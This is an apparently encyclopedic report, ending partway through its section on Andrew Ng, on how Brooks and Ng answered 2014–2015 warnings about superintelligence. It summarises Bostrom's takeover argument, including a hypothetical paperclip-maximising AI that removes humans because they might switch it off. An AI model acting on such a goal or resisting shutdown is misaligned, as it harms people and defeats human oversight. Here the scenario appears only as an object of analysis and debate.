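# How Rodney Brooks, Andrew Ng and Mark Zuckerberg answered warnings about superintelligence, 2014–2015

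## The warnings about superintelligence in 2014 and early 2015

In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day surpass human beings, escape their control and even drive them to extinction. Several people who built robots and learning systems disagreed in public. The best known were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms and on how far AI had come by 2014.

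### AI in 2014

Narrow AI is a system that performs one kind of task, such as playing chess. Bostrom (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play like a grandmaster, though people once supposed that this would require broad intelligence. He wrote of such a program, "It plays chess; it can do no other." Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. A single program that could work as an accountant, a translator or an engineer would qualify, but none existed in 2014. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including physics, investing, negotiation and programming.

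An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that might follow once AI systems can improve AI systems. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described it. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all such work would design better machines, which would in turn design better ones. In a passage that Bostrom reprinted, Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

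Most of the excitement of the early 2010s came from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a web of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, so no programmer has to write the rule. Bostrom's example is an older network that learned to distinguish submarines, mines and sea life by their sonar signals more accurately than human experts could. Deep learning applied the same principle with more layers, more data and faster processors. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2014 such networks could label photographs and transcribe speech well enough for commercial products.

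Nearly every AI system in use was narrow, and there was much that no AI method could do. Common sense and understanding ordinary language had proved so hard that many researchers expected solving them fully to be about as difficult as building human-level AI. The best programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs, and Bostrom thought they might need about another decade to beat the world champion.

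### Who warned, and in what words

Hawking wrote the first of the warnings with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The British newspaper The Independent published it on 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, under a headline that ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Hawking and his co-authors expected autonomous weapons to be the near-term problem and economic upheaval the medium-term one. They saw no physical law that would stop machines from eventually out-thinking brains, and wrote of AI that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Their main complaint was that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing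 serious research on the risks. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on.

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied very long-term risks. His book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September (Chen, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, 2014). On 3 August Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is not needed after that. Pasick reproduced both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous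 Than Nukes* (2014).

Musk made his most quoted remark on 24 October at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Musk also called for international regulation, according to Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. He said at the symposium that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

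In November Musk went further in a comment on the website Edge, putting the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in a "five year timeframe", or ten years at most. No other warning in this series gave so near a date. He said he did not mean narrow AI. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but reporters had already copied it for articles such as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

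Hawking told the BBC on 2 December that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to a report by the news agency AFP in Space Daily, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). He said that existing AI had been very useful, but that full AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

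The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which was calmer than the earlier warnings. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at the outset. Thousands of people added their names later. The signatories include Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, the three founders of the AI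 company DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

These signatures show that some AI researchers were worried, as well as people outside the field. They are weak evidence that the signers agreed with Bostrom, though, because the text was so mild that a researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could have signed it comfortably.

On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for a worldwide research grants programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub reposted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He added that he agreed with them. According to CSER, most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for related research in fields such as economics, law and ethics. The $10 million was among the first large sums for research on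 keeping advanced AI safe before such AI exists.

### Bostrom's argument

Musk and many commentators pointed to Bostrom's book as the place where the reasoning could be found. The policy researcher Miles Brundage laid out its logic in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has an argument map of it, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. The central chain has five steps:

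1. Several technical routes lead towards machines that match and then exceed human intelligence, so there is a serious possibility that people will build a superintelligence this century.
2. Once AI systems can do AI research, progress could speed up sharply. A single project might then pull so far ahead of the others that nobody could stop its system from achieving its objective.
3. Intelligence does not bring good objectives with it. More or less any level of ability can go with more or less any final goal, a claim that Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, have the sole aim of counting blades of grass.
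4. Very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and staying switched on (these are instrumental goals).
5. A superintelligence whose objective leaves out human welfare would therefore plausibly destroy humanity in the course of pursuing it. People need to work out how to give such a system a safe objective before they build one.

Bostrom's stock example, which he repeated in the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to remove humans even if it didn't dislike them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Their bodies also contain atoms that could become paperclips.

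The second step drew the most expert doubt. Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as a simple ratio:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving further. When the system itself supplies most of the effort, each gain in intelligence increases optimisation power, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Brundage collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the whole world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the assumed link between effort and progress.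 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block AI progress. Brundage judged that the book hardly settled the matter but had shown an intelligence explosion to be a possibility worth studying. If Hanson was right, the argument no longer supports a lone machine taking over the world, but the problem of badly chosen objectives in steps three and four remains.

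Bostrom did not say that human-level AI was near. He reported a set of expert surveys whose combined median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, but he objected that these figures put too little weight on later dates. When asked in the interview how long the world had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered, "Nobody knows." He had been bolder in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the 2014 book, he gave a higher probability than the surveyed experts did to superintelligence following soon after human-level AI, which was easy to mistake for a claim that human-level AI itself was near.

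Bostrom also did not assume that the machine would be conscious. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", or felt experience. In a footnote, he set aside as irrelevant the question of whether a machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something. Both passages appear in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a January 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The essay draws a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had reason to care which moves the computer would make, but not whether it had an inner life.

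### What most readers saw

Few people encountered the argument in this form. Musk's tweet of August 2014 was about AI, but the headline on Pasick's report of it was about robots. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising". In January 2015, The Christian Science Monitor published *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. Business Insider had already reported the deleted Edge comment under the headline *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*. AFP compared Hawking's BBC remarks to the *Terminator* films. Bostrom had said in his interview that his concern had "nothing in particular to do with robotics", and that film plots are a poor guide because writers choose them to entertain.

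Musk and Hawking were also partly responsible. Musk himself brought up the demon, HAL and the five-year deadline. Hawking's few sentences to the BBC covered the intelligence explosion, the second step of Bostrom's argument, but left out the third and fourth, which concern objectives. Listeners who heard only that machines would become much cleverer than people, and that people would then perish, had to supply a motive themselves, and they could take one from the films. Hawking tried to correct this in October 2015, when he wrote in answer to readers' questions on Reddit, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Tegmark (2015) reprinted his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

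By then many critics had replied to the version of the warning familiar from films. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI researcher answered Hawking by arguing that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. Only the last argument bears directly on what a machine could achieve, and so on Bostrom's case. Brundage complained that a series of opinion pieces pointed to the limits of present-day AI as if that answered a book about systems that might be decades away.

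The makers of AI products and research systems who rejected the warnings, called "builders" in this report, were thus answering a mixture of Bostrom's argument and the popular story of a robot uprising. Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and in 2014 was developing Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, at his company Rethink Robotics. Ng became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in May 2014 and led its deep-learning research, including work on a new speech-recognition system. Zuckerberg ran Facebook, where LeCun's laboratory was training deep networks to recognise faces and interpret pictures and text.

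## Rodney Brooks: why AI would remain a tool for centuries

Seventeen days after Musk spoke of summoning the demon, Brooks replied on the blog of his company, Rethink Robotics. The robotics site Robohub reprinted the post the next day, 11 November, as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks wrote that "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" were speculating about malevolent machines, but he did not name Musk, Hawking or Bostrom. The fear was an old one, familiar from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that it knows better than its builders and starts killing them. Brooks told readers to relax, because he thought it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

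### What a cat recogniser lacks

Brooks agreed that deep learning had made real progress, but he argued that people outside the field had mistaken it for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence", a far larger task. He used "volition" to mean a machine having intentions, goals or wants of its own.

His main example was a network that recognises cats in videos. He wrote that such a network has found a category that correlates with cats but captures very little of what makes something a cat, or of the fact that cats and dogs are much more alike than either is like a salamander. It cannot explain how it knows that a cat is in the picture, what follows from that, or when the knowledge applies. It also cannot work out what would be different if what it "knows" were false. Deep learning gives a machine no intent and no "overarching goals" either. A malevolent AI would need all of this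 and more, because being evil towards people requires both intent and an understanding of what people want and how they behave.

Brooks thought the Roomba, one of his own products, might have more volition than any other robot in the world, since most of the others repeated fixed motions or had a human operator deciding what to do from second to second. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved and avoids falling down stairs. When its acoustic sensors pick up the rattle of dirt in the suction system, it circles the spot until the rattle drops below a set threshold. But it treats a person as one more obstacle, whereas even sheep, Brooks pointed out, have a special category for humans. The Roomba does not know that humans exist, that they have anything to do with the dirt, or that it is cleaning their house.

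Baxter, the factory robot, had a little less volition than a Roomba but was more dexterous and more aware of people. It detected when it had dropped a part, and it stopped and backed off when it bumped into someone. It did not understand that the person in its way and the person who had trained it belonged to the same category.

One possible remedy was to give such a robot the wide knowledge of a system like Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Brooks said that nobody was really trying, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. The main obstacle was the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a computer come to refer to things in the world. A program can store the sentence "cups hold coffee" and still be unable to find a cup on a table. Doug Lenat and his team at the Cyc project had spent decades writing millions of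 logical sentences to capture the common sense people pick up in childhood. At MIT, Pushpinder Singh had set up a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where volunteers typed facts in plain English and software extracted millions of relationships from them. Both collections were useful to researchers, but neither had given an AI system even a simple understanding of the world.

These two projects were good evidence that nobody could produce common sense by collecting statements one at a time. Systems that learn from huge amounts of ordinary text hardly existed in 2014, and the projects were much weaker evidence about them.

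### Birds, brains and the wait for new ideas

Brooks explained why AI would take so long by comparing it with flight. People had been building winged aircraft for more than a century, but only very recently had Russ Tedrake and others at MIT made one land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Faster computers had helped a little, but most of the advance came from working out the mathematics of how a wing stalls, or loses lift. Brooks thought more computation alone was similarly unlikely to produce a machine that has intentions and understands the world.

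MIRI called this "an entirely correct point" but said that it applied to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by about 2029 by extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Bostrom had not argued that way. The comparison with flight also gives only limited reason for calm, because a machine can change the world, for good or ill, without matching an animal at what the animal does best. Aircraft carried passengers across oceans and destroyed cities long before any of them could perch.

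Brooks also doubted that brains are computers. In the 1930s Alan Turing based his model of computation on the people, then known as computers, who did long calculations by following simple rules. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used a very abstract picture of neurons to show how hardware might compute. Brooks argued that scientists had first used the brain as a metaphor for the computer and then reversed the metaphor. He would not believe that anyone could simulate a human cortex in the next 50 years until he saw a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all of the worm's behaviour. He was tentative about this ("Maybe, but perhaps not"), and he later returned to it in a talk on the "cul-de-sac of the computational metaphor", listed in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*. His doubt is mainly an objection to copying a human brain in software, only one of the routes to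 superintelligence that Bostrom discussed.

The essay closes by arguing that, to succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo human hands, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. Each of these called for much harder innovations than landing on a branch, and Brooks expected the work to occupy thousands of scientists and engineers for, "most likely, centuries". He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Robots using it would be useful tools but would probably not be aware of people in any serious way.

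### The argument in steps

Brooks wrote for a blog and did not list his premises. The table below reconstructs them and sorts them into three kinds: what a machine would have to be like to threaten people (agency), how long it would take to build one (time), and whether the danger deserves attention now (value of worrying).

| Step | Concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI is a threat only if it is malevolent. | Agency |
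| 2. Malevolence takes an intention to do harm and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour. | Agency |
| 3. To succeed, a malevolent AI must also understand the world directly, out-manipulate people and outwit them. | Agency |
| 4. Deep learning supplies none of these things, and faster computers alone will not supply them. | Time |
| 5. The missing innovations will most likely take centuries. | Time |
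| 6. Worrying now about so distant a danger is a waste of time. | Value of worrying |
| Conclusion: AI will remain a useful tool, and people should get on with improving it. | |

Brooks's evidence was strongest for step 4, at least as a description of AI in 2014. He knew the machines first-hand, and nobody on the other side claimed that a Roomba or a program that recognised cats wanted anything.

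The essay omits step 1, although the contrast in its title between a tool and a threat depends on it. Without that step, what Brooks said about volition doesn't rule out a machine that does great harm while pursuing an objective its designers chose badly. Stuart Russell made this objection in a reply that MIRI quoted, saying the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", which doesn't require consciousness.

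Brooks supported step 5 with the comparison to flight and his own judgment. But he also wrote that the time scale of AI was "a completely open question" and cited a study of 95 failed or unproven predictions to show that everyone was guessing, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of centuries. For step 6, he called worry about evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time" without arguing the point. Few readers would have asked for an argument if malevolent AI really were centuries away, but anyone less sure of step 5 needed one, because preparing for a possible danger can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to arrive soon.

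A writer for the technology site Motherboard found the case against killer robots excellent but noted that Brooks was selling a robot that could put poorly paid people out of work. In the writer's view, Brooks and Musk had both steered the discussion away from harms already under way, such as drones and automation.

### Thirty years of building robots

Brooks's habit of bringing sheep and lizards into discussions of superintelligence came from his research. He recalled on his blog that he changed direction when he arrived at MIT in the autumn of 1984, and that a year later he submitted a paper on a new way to control a mobile robot. Two reviewers recommended against publishing it, but the editor, George Bekey, published it. It became one of the founding papers of behaviour-based robotics.

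Robots of that period usually gathered readings from their sensors, built an internal model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks left out the central model and gave the robot several simple behaviours that ran at the same time, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. If a higher layer failed, the lower ones kept working. When a Roomba detects the sound of dirt, it circles the spot using a behaviour of this kind, without any concept of a house.

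In his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks defended the approach with an argument from evolution, which Buteau quotes in *lessons from rodney brooks*. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, and comparatively little time to get from there to language and reasoning. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing were the hard part. Someone who believes this will measure AI by the animals it can match, and will expect human-level AI only after machines have surpassed insects, lizards and dogs.

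Brooks's work with his companies also gave him practical reasons for caution. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017), he described the six robots that iRobot donated after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. They opened doors, measured radiation and sent back pictures of dials that nobody could safely approach. Their software could build maps, plan paths, right a robot that had fallen over and retrace its route if it lost contact with the operators. People at a console decided nearly everything else, including how to turn a particular door handle. Brooks visited the site in April 2014, about half a year before he wrote his 2014 essay. He contrasted these machines with the humanoid robots that companies showed on stage, which typically had about six hidden operators. He added that most AI had "gotten a pass" on reliability because a person was there to fill in whatever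 it missed, whereas a robot working among stairs and rubble got no such help.

This experience made Brooks an unusually good judge of robots. It was less certain to help him judge software that plans, writes or does research, which has far less need of hands because it can affect the world through networks and the people who act on its output.

### From volition to competence

In January 2015 the website Edge published replies from nearly 200 scientists and writers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Brooks's reply, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), was more careful than the blog post. It began by discussing the words "think" and "intelligence", which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had called suitcase words because people pack many meanings into them. Those meanings include performance, which is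 doing a particular task well, and competence, the broader ability that people normally infer from a performance. The inference works for people, since a person who translates a news story can also answer questions about it, but Brooks argued that it fails for machines.

Brooks's simplest example was chess. Programs on ordinary laptops had higher ratings than any human player had ever reached, but they all worked by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Such a program can't explain why a type of move is good or use the explanation to teach a pupil, and it doesn't know that it is playing a game. Brooks wrote that making it stronger brings it no closer to competence in chess.

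His second case was a network that labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks granted that this was far better than researchers five years earlier would have predicted for 2014. But the network located the baby in the picture only roughly and probabilistically. It might have learned to detect patches that look like eyes and patches that look like feet without learning how eyes and feet fit together, so it could label a grotesque collage of body parts "baby". A robot also could not use it to work out where to reach to pick the baby up. Researchers were working on such gaps, and Brooks admitted that no one knew how hard the work would be. He recalled that many had once wrongly seen no future in backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning.

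Brooks concluded that fears of AI systems conquering people or making them irrelevant were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared people who held these fears to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects warp drive.

In this version of the argument, Brooks no longer mentioned volition. He relied instead on the claim that skill at one task is little evidence of skill at others, which is a sounder basis because it does not depend on what a machine wants. It is a good reason not to infer human-level AI from a chess program or an image labeller. It does not show that a machine must be competent in the human sense to defeat people at something that matters, since Kasparov lost to a computer that did not know it was playing chess. Nor does it rule out machines that perform well at more and more tasks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later made a general objection to statements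 about what AI cannot do. In a comment published with Edge's conference proceedings, he wrote that they were "trivial if they refer to the present" and that nobody had defended them as claims about the next 30 years or so.

Other sceptics in the collection left the question more open. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that he knew of no system able to set off an intelligence explosion but that "we cannot rule out the possibility". In an extract in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he proposed limiting the resources a machine could give to other machines it had designed.

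Brooks became more emphatic over the following year. In a second essay for Edge, about the AI news of 2015, he complained that commentators had jumped so far ahead of the state of the art that they were discussing magic, and so could draw any conclusion they wished or feared. He praised the new speech-recognition systems but saw no scientific reason to expect a sudden and sustained series of breakthroughs. Older researchers had heard such predictions in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s. He expected progress to be "slow and steady, and not explosive, and not existentially dangerous".

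In August 2017, Brooks gave a shorter horizon that did not contradict his earlier one. He wrote in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* that "the next few decades" would bring neither benevolent nor malevolent AI with any internal understanding of those terms. He objected to regulating AI to address "imagined pitfalls" and said people should worry about others using AI for malevolent purposes. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018), he wondered whether humans might simply not be intelligent enough to build human-level AI.

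### Palm Springs, March 2018

Brooks debated Sam Harris at a private conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs, California. Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, took the risk from superintelligence seriously. Metz (2018) used a recording to report the exchange in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

Harris argued that the world was in an arms race towards advanced AI, so researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks answered, "This is something you have made up," implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. Harris replied that he would take this personally "if it actually made sense".

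When the moderator invited questions, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, took the microphone. He promised not to grandstand, but Brooks urged him on, and he walked onto the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes. He said existing AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend much time worrying about superintelligence. He also said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument".

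Etzioni was wrong to suggest that no AI researchers shared the concern. Russell had been arguing for it since 2014, and Metz noted that DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading laboratories, both had groups working on AI safety by then. The recording cannot show how many researchers agreed with them.

Brooks fairly objected that nobody could test Harris's claim, but the same objection applied to Brooks's own forecast that AI would remain a tool for centuries, which no one in the room would live to check. He had already begun to make other forecasts that people could check.

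### The scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, so that people could "hold me to whether I turn out to be right or wrong". He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year and marked the most distant "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

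The reviews show how his view of AI changed. In January 2022 he wrote that the field was "still back in phlogiston land", according to New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022). Chemists used phlogiston, an imaginary substance, to explain fire before they knew about oxygen. Eleven months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a deep network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

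In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thought that his predictions had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. The table gives his main forecasts about AI and robots, with his verdicts up to the summer of 2026.

| Forecast made in January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
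| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, and much further off |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Laboratory not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 to 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
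| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks answered "No and yes" to whether he had seen language models coming. He had correctly predicted that something big would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key idea. But he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and at the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might combine neural networks with symbolic logic. He also conceded that ChatGPT and similar models had gone far beyond the Turing test, which judges whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

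Brooks maintained that the performance of LLMs was misleading. In his account, an LLM has learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts, so it gives "something that sounds like an answer". His first encounter with ChatGPT had confirmed this for him. When he asked how to adapt a piece of software to a new Apple chip, it gave detailed instructions that relied on functions that did not exist. He therefore expected the important work to go into mechanisms that keep LLMs "boxed in". He said this had already brought real progress in coding assistants, a "high impact, but narrow use field".

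Two things in this account fit poorly with Brooks's 2014 essay. First, he now says that language models must have controls around them if people are to avoid "dangerous" uses. He is worried about confident errors, not a machine takeover, and he does not credit the models with intentions. Even so, a system that needs controls despite having no volition is both a tool and a hazard, which his original title did not allow for. Second, he describes programming as a narrow use. Writing software, which has no line in his 2018 table, is a large part of AI research, so it is the ability most relevant to Bostrom's claim that AI systems might speed up the improvement of AI.

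He has conceded almost nothing about robots. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He explains the slow progress with a distinction he drew in 1991 between situated machines, which respond to the world around them as things happen, and embodied machines, which have bodies and feel the results of their own actions. A talking robot face can be situated without being embodied in any useful sense. Brooks thinks that companies now train humanoid robots as if forces and inertia hardly mattered, which turns them into "just apps with legs and arms". A robot has to account for forces and inertia when it helps a frail person out of a bath, for example.

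The scoring favours pessimists, because a forecast of the form "no earlier than 2028" comes true unless the technology arrives early. When something has seemed to arrive early, Brooks has sometimes disputed that it was what he meant. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere in an area would arrive no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that the Google company Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he declined to count it in full because remote staff help the cars. A power cut in December 2025 gave his objection some support. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and so many of them requested human confirmation that they blocked junctions.

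In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared his forecasts about elderly care and parcel delivery correct 18 months early, because he saw no prospect of either robot by 2028. He also warned that he may have been too optimistic about a robot that could get around an ordinary American home, which he had expected as an expensive product from 2030. The forecasts about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old remain unchanged. The list has never included malevolent AI or superintelligence, so Brooks has neither scored nor withdrawn his claim that AI would remain a tool for centuries.

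Brooks (2026) most recently restated his argument about time in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted on 1 August, which separated the speed of research from the speeds of hype, large-scale use and economic change. He wrote that new ideas take 10 to 20 years, and often longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and technologies that reshaped the world economy took over 50 years of continuous use at scale. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, someone, evidently Brooks, replied under the post that this was the "this time is different" mistake.

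The history supports Brooks's claim that businesses adopt new technology slowly. It is less relevant to the warnings of 2014, because Bostrom's scenario begins with a single project whose system gets ahead of all the others. That system could become dangerous before most companies had adopted anything like it.

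## Andrew Ng: the comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Ng objected more to spending research time on the dangers of AI in 2015 than to the idea that AI might one day be dangerous. He had taught machine learning at Stanford and helped start Google Brain. In 2012, a Google Brain network much like the one in Brooks's main example learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. At Baidu, Ng led the work of turning such networks into products. His comparison with overpopulation on Mars became one of the best-known replies to Musk and Hawking, though people usually repeated it in a shorter and harsher form than his original.

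### How the wording changed

Ng had already dismissed the warnings in early February 2015, without mentioning Mars. In an email that Garling (2015) printed in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, he called the fears of "evil killer robots" overblown and the hype about them "an unnecessary distraction".

Ng made the Mars comparison later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion. The interview is now online at Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". The interviewer asked whether 40 more years of progress and faster computers might produce sentient AI. Ng gave no date, but said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

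Ng then said that he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He imagined that in a few hundred years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of its pollution, and that someone might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". In this version, he accepted that the problem could become real and urgent.

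Ng used the comparison again in March 2015 at the chipmaker Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference. Musk took part in a question-and-answer session at the same conference, according to JetsonHacks' *GTC 2015 Keynotes* (2015). The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes Ng as saying that spring that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future", but that he didn't work on the problem for the same reason that he didn't "worry" about overpopulation on Mars.

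A year later, at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco, Ng shortened it to "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) also reported a milder remark from the same talk, that Ng did not object to other people starting committees to study the question but didn't want to be on one. In January 2017, he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that the worry was only "a little bit like" worrying about Mars. By November, a version with a new ending was circulating. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted the ending as "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

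These versions have different meanings. In February 2015 Ng was explaining how he spent his own working hours, while the 2016 version is a judgment on anyone who worries. The 2017 ending adds a prediction that people will see the danger early enough to deal with it, for which Ng had offered no evidence. Blumenthal and colleagues also set the remark against an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Ng's argument did not apply to such weapons, because they need neither human-level AI nor evil intentions, though his phrase "killer robots" made it easy to think it did.

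### Four separate claims

In the interviews of 2015, Ng made four claims that do not depend on one another in any simple way:

1. There was no visible path from existing software to machines that "turn evil".
2. Intelligence is different from sentience, and software was gaining only intelligence.
3. Human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.
4. Ng did not know how to work productively on so distant a problem.

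He gave his reasons for the first in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*. Almost all the money made from AI came from supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with its correct output. For example, an email might be paired with a label saying whether it is spam, or an audio clip with its transcript. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason why the talk of superintelligence was overblown. People also learn by looking at the world without anyone labelling it, and the algorithms for doing this were rudimentary.

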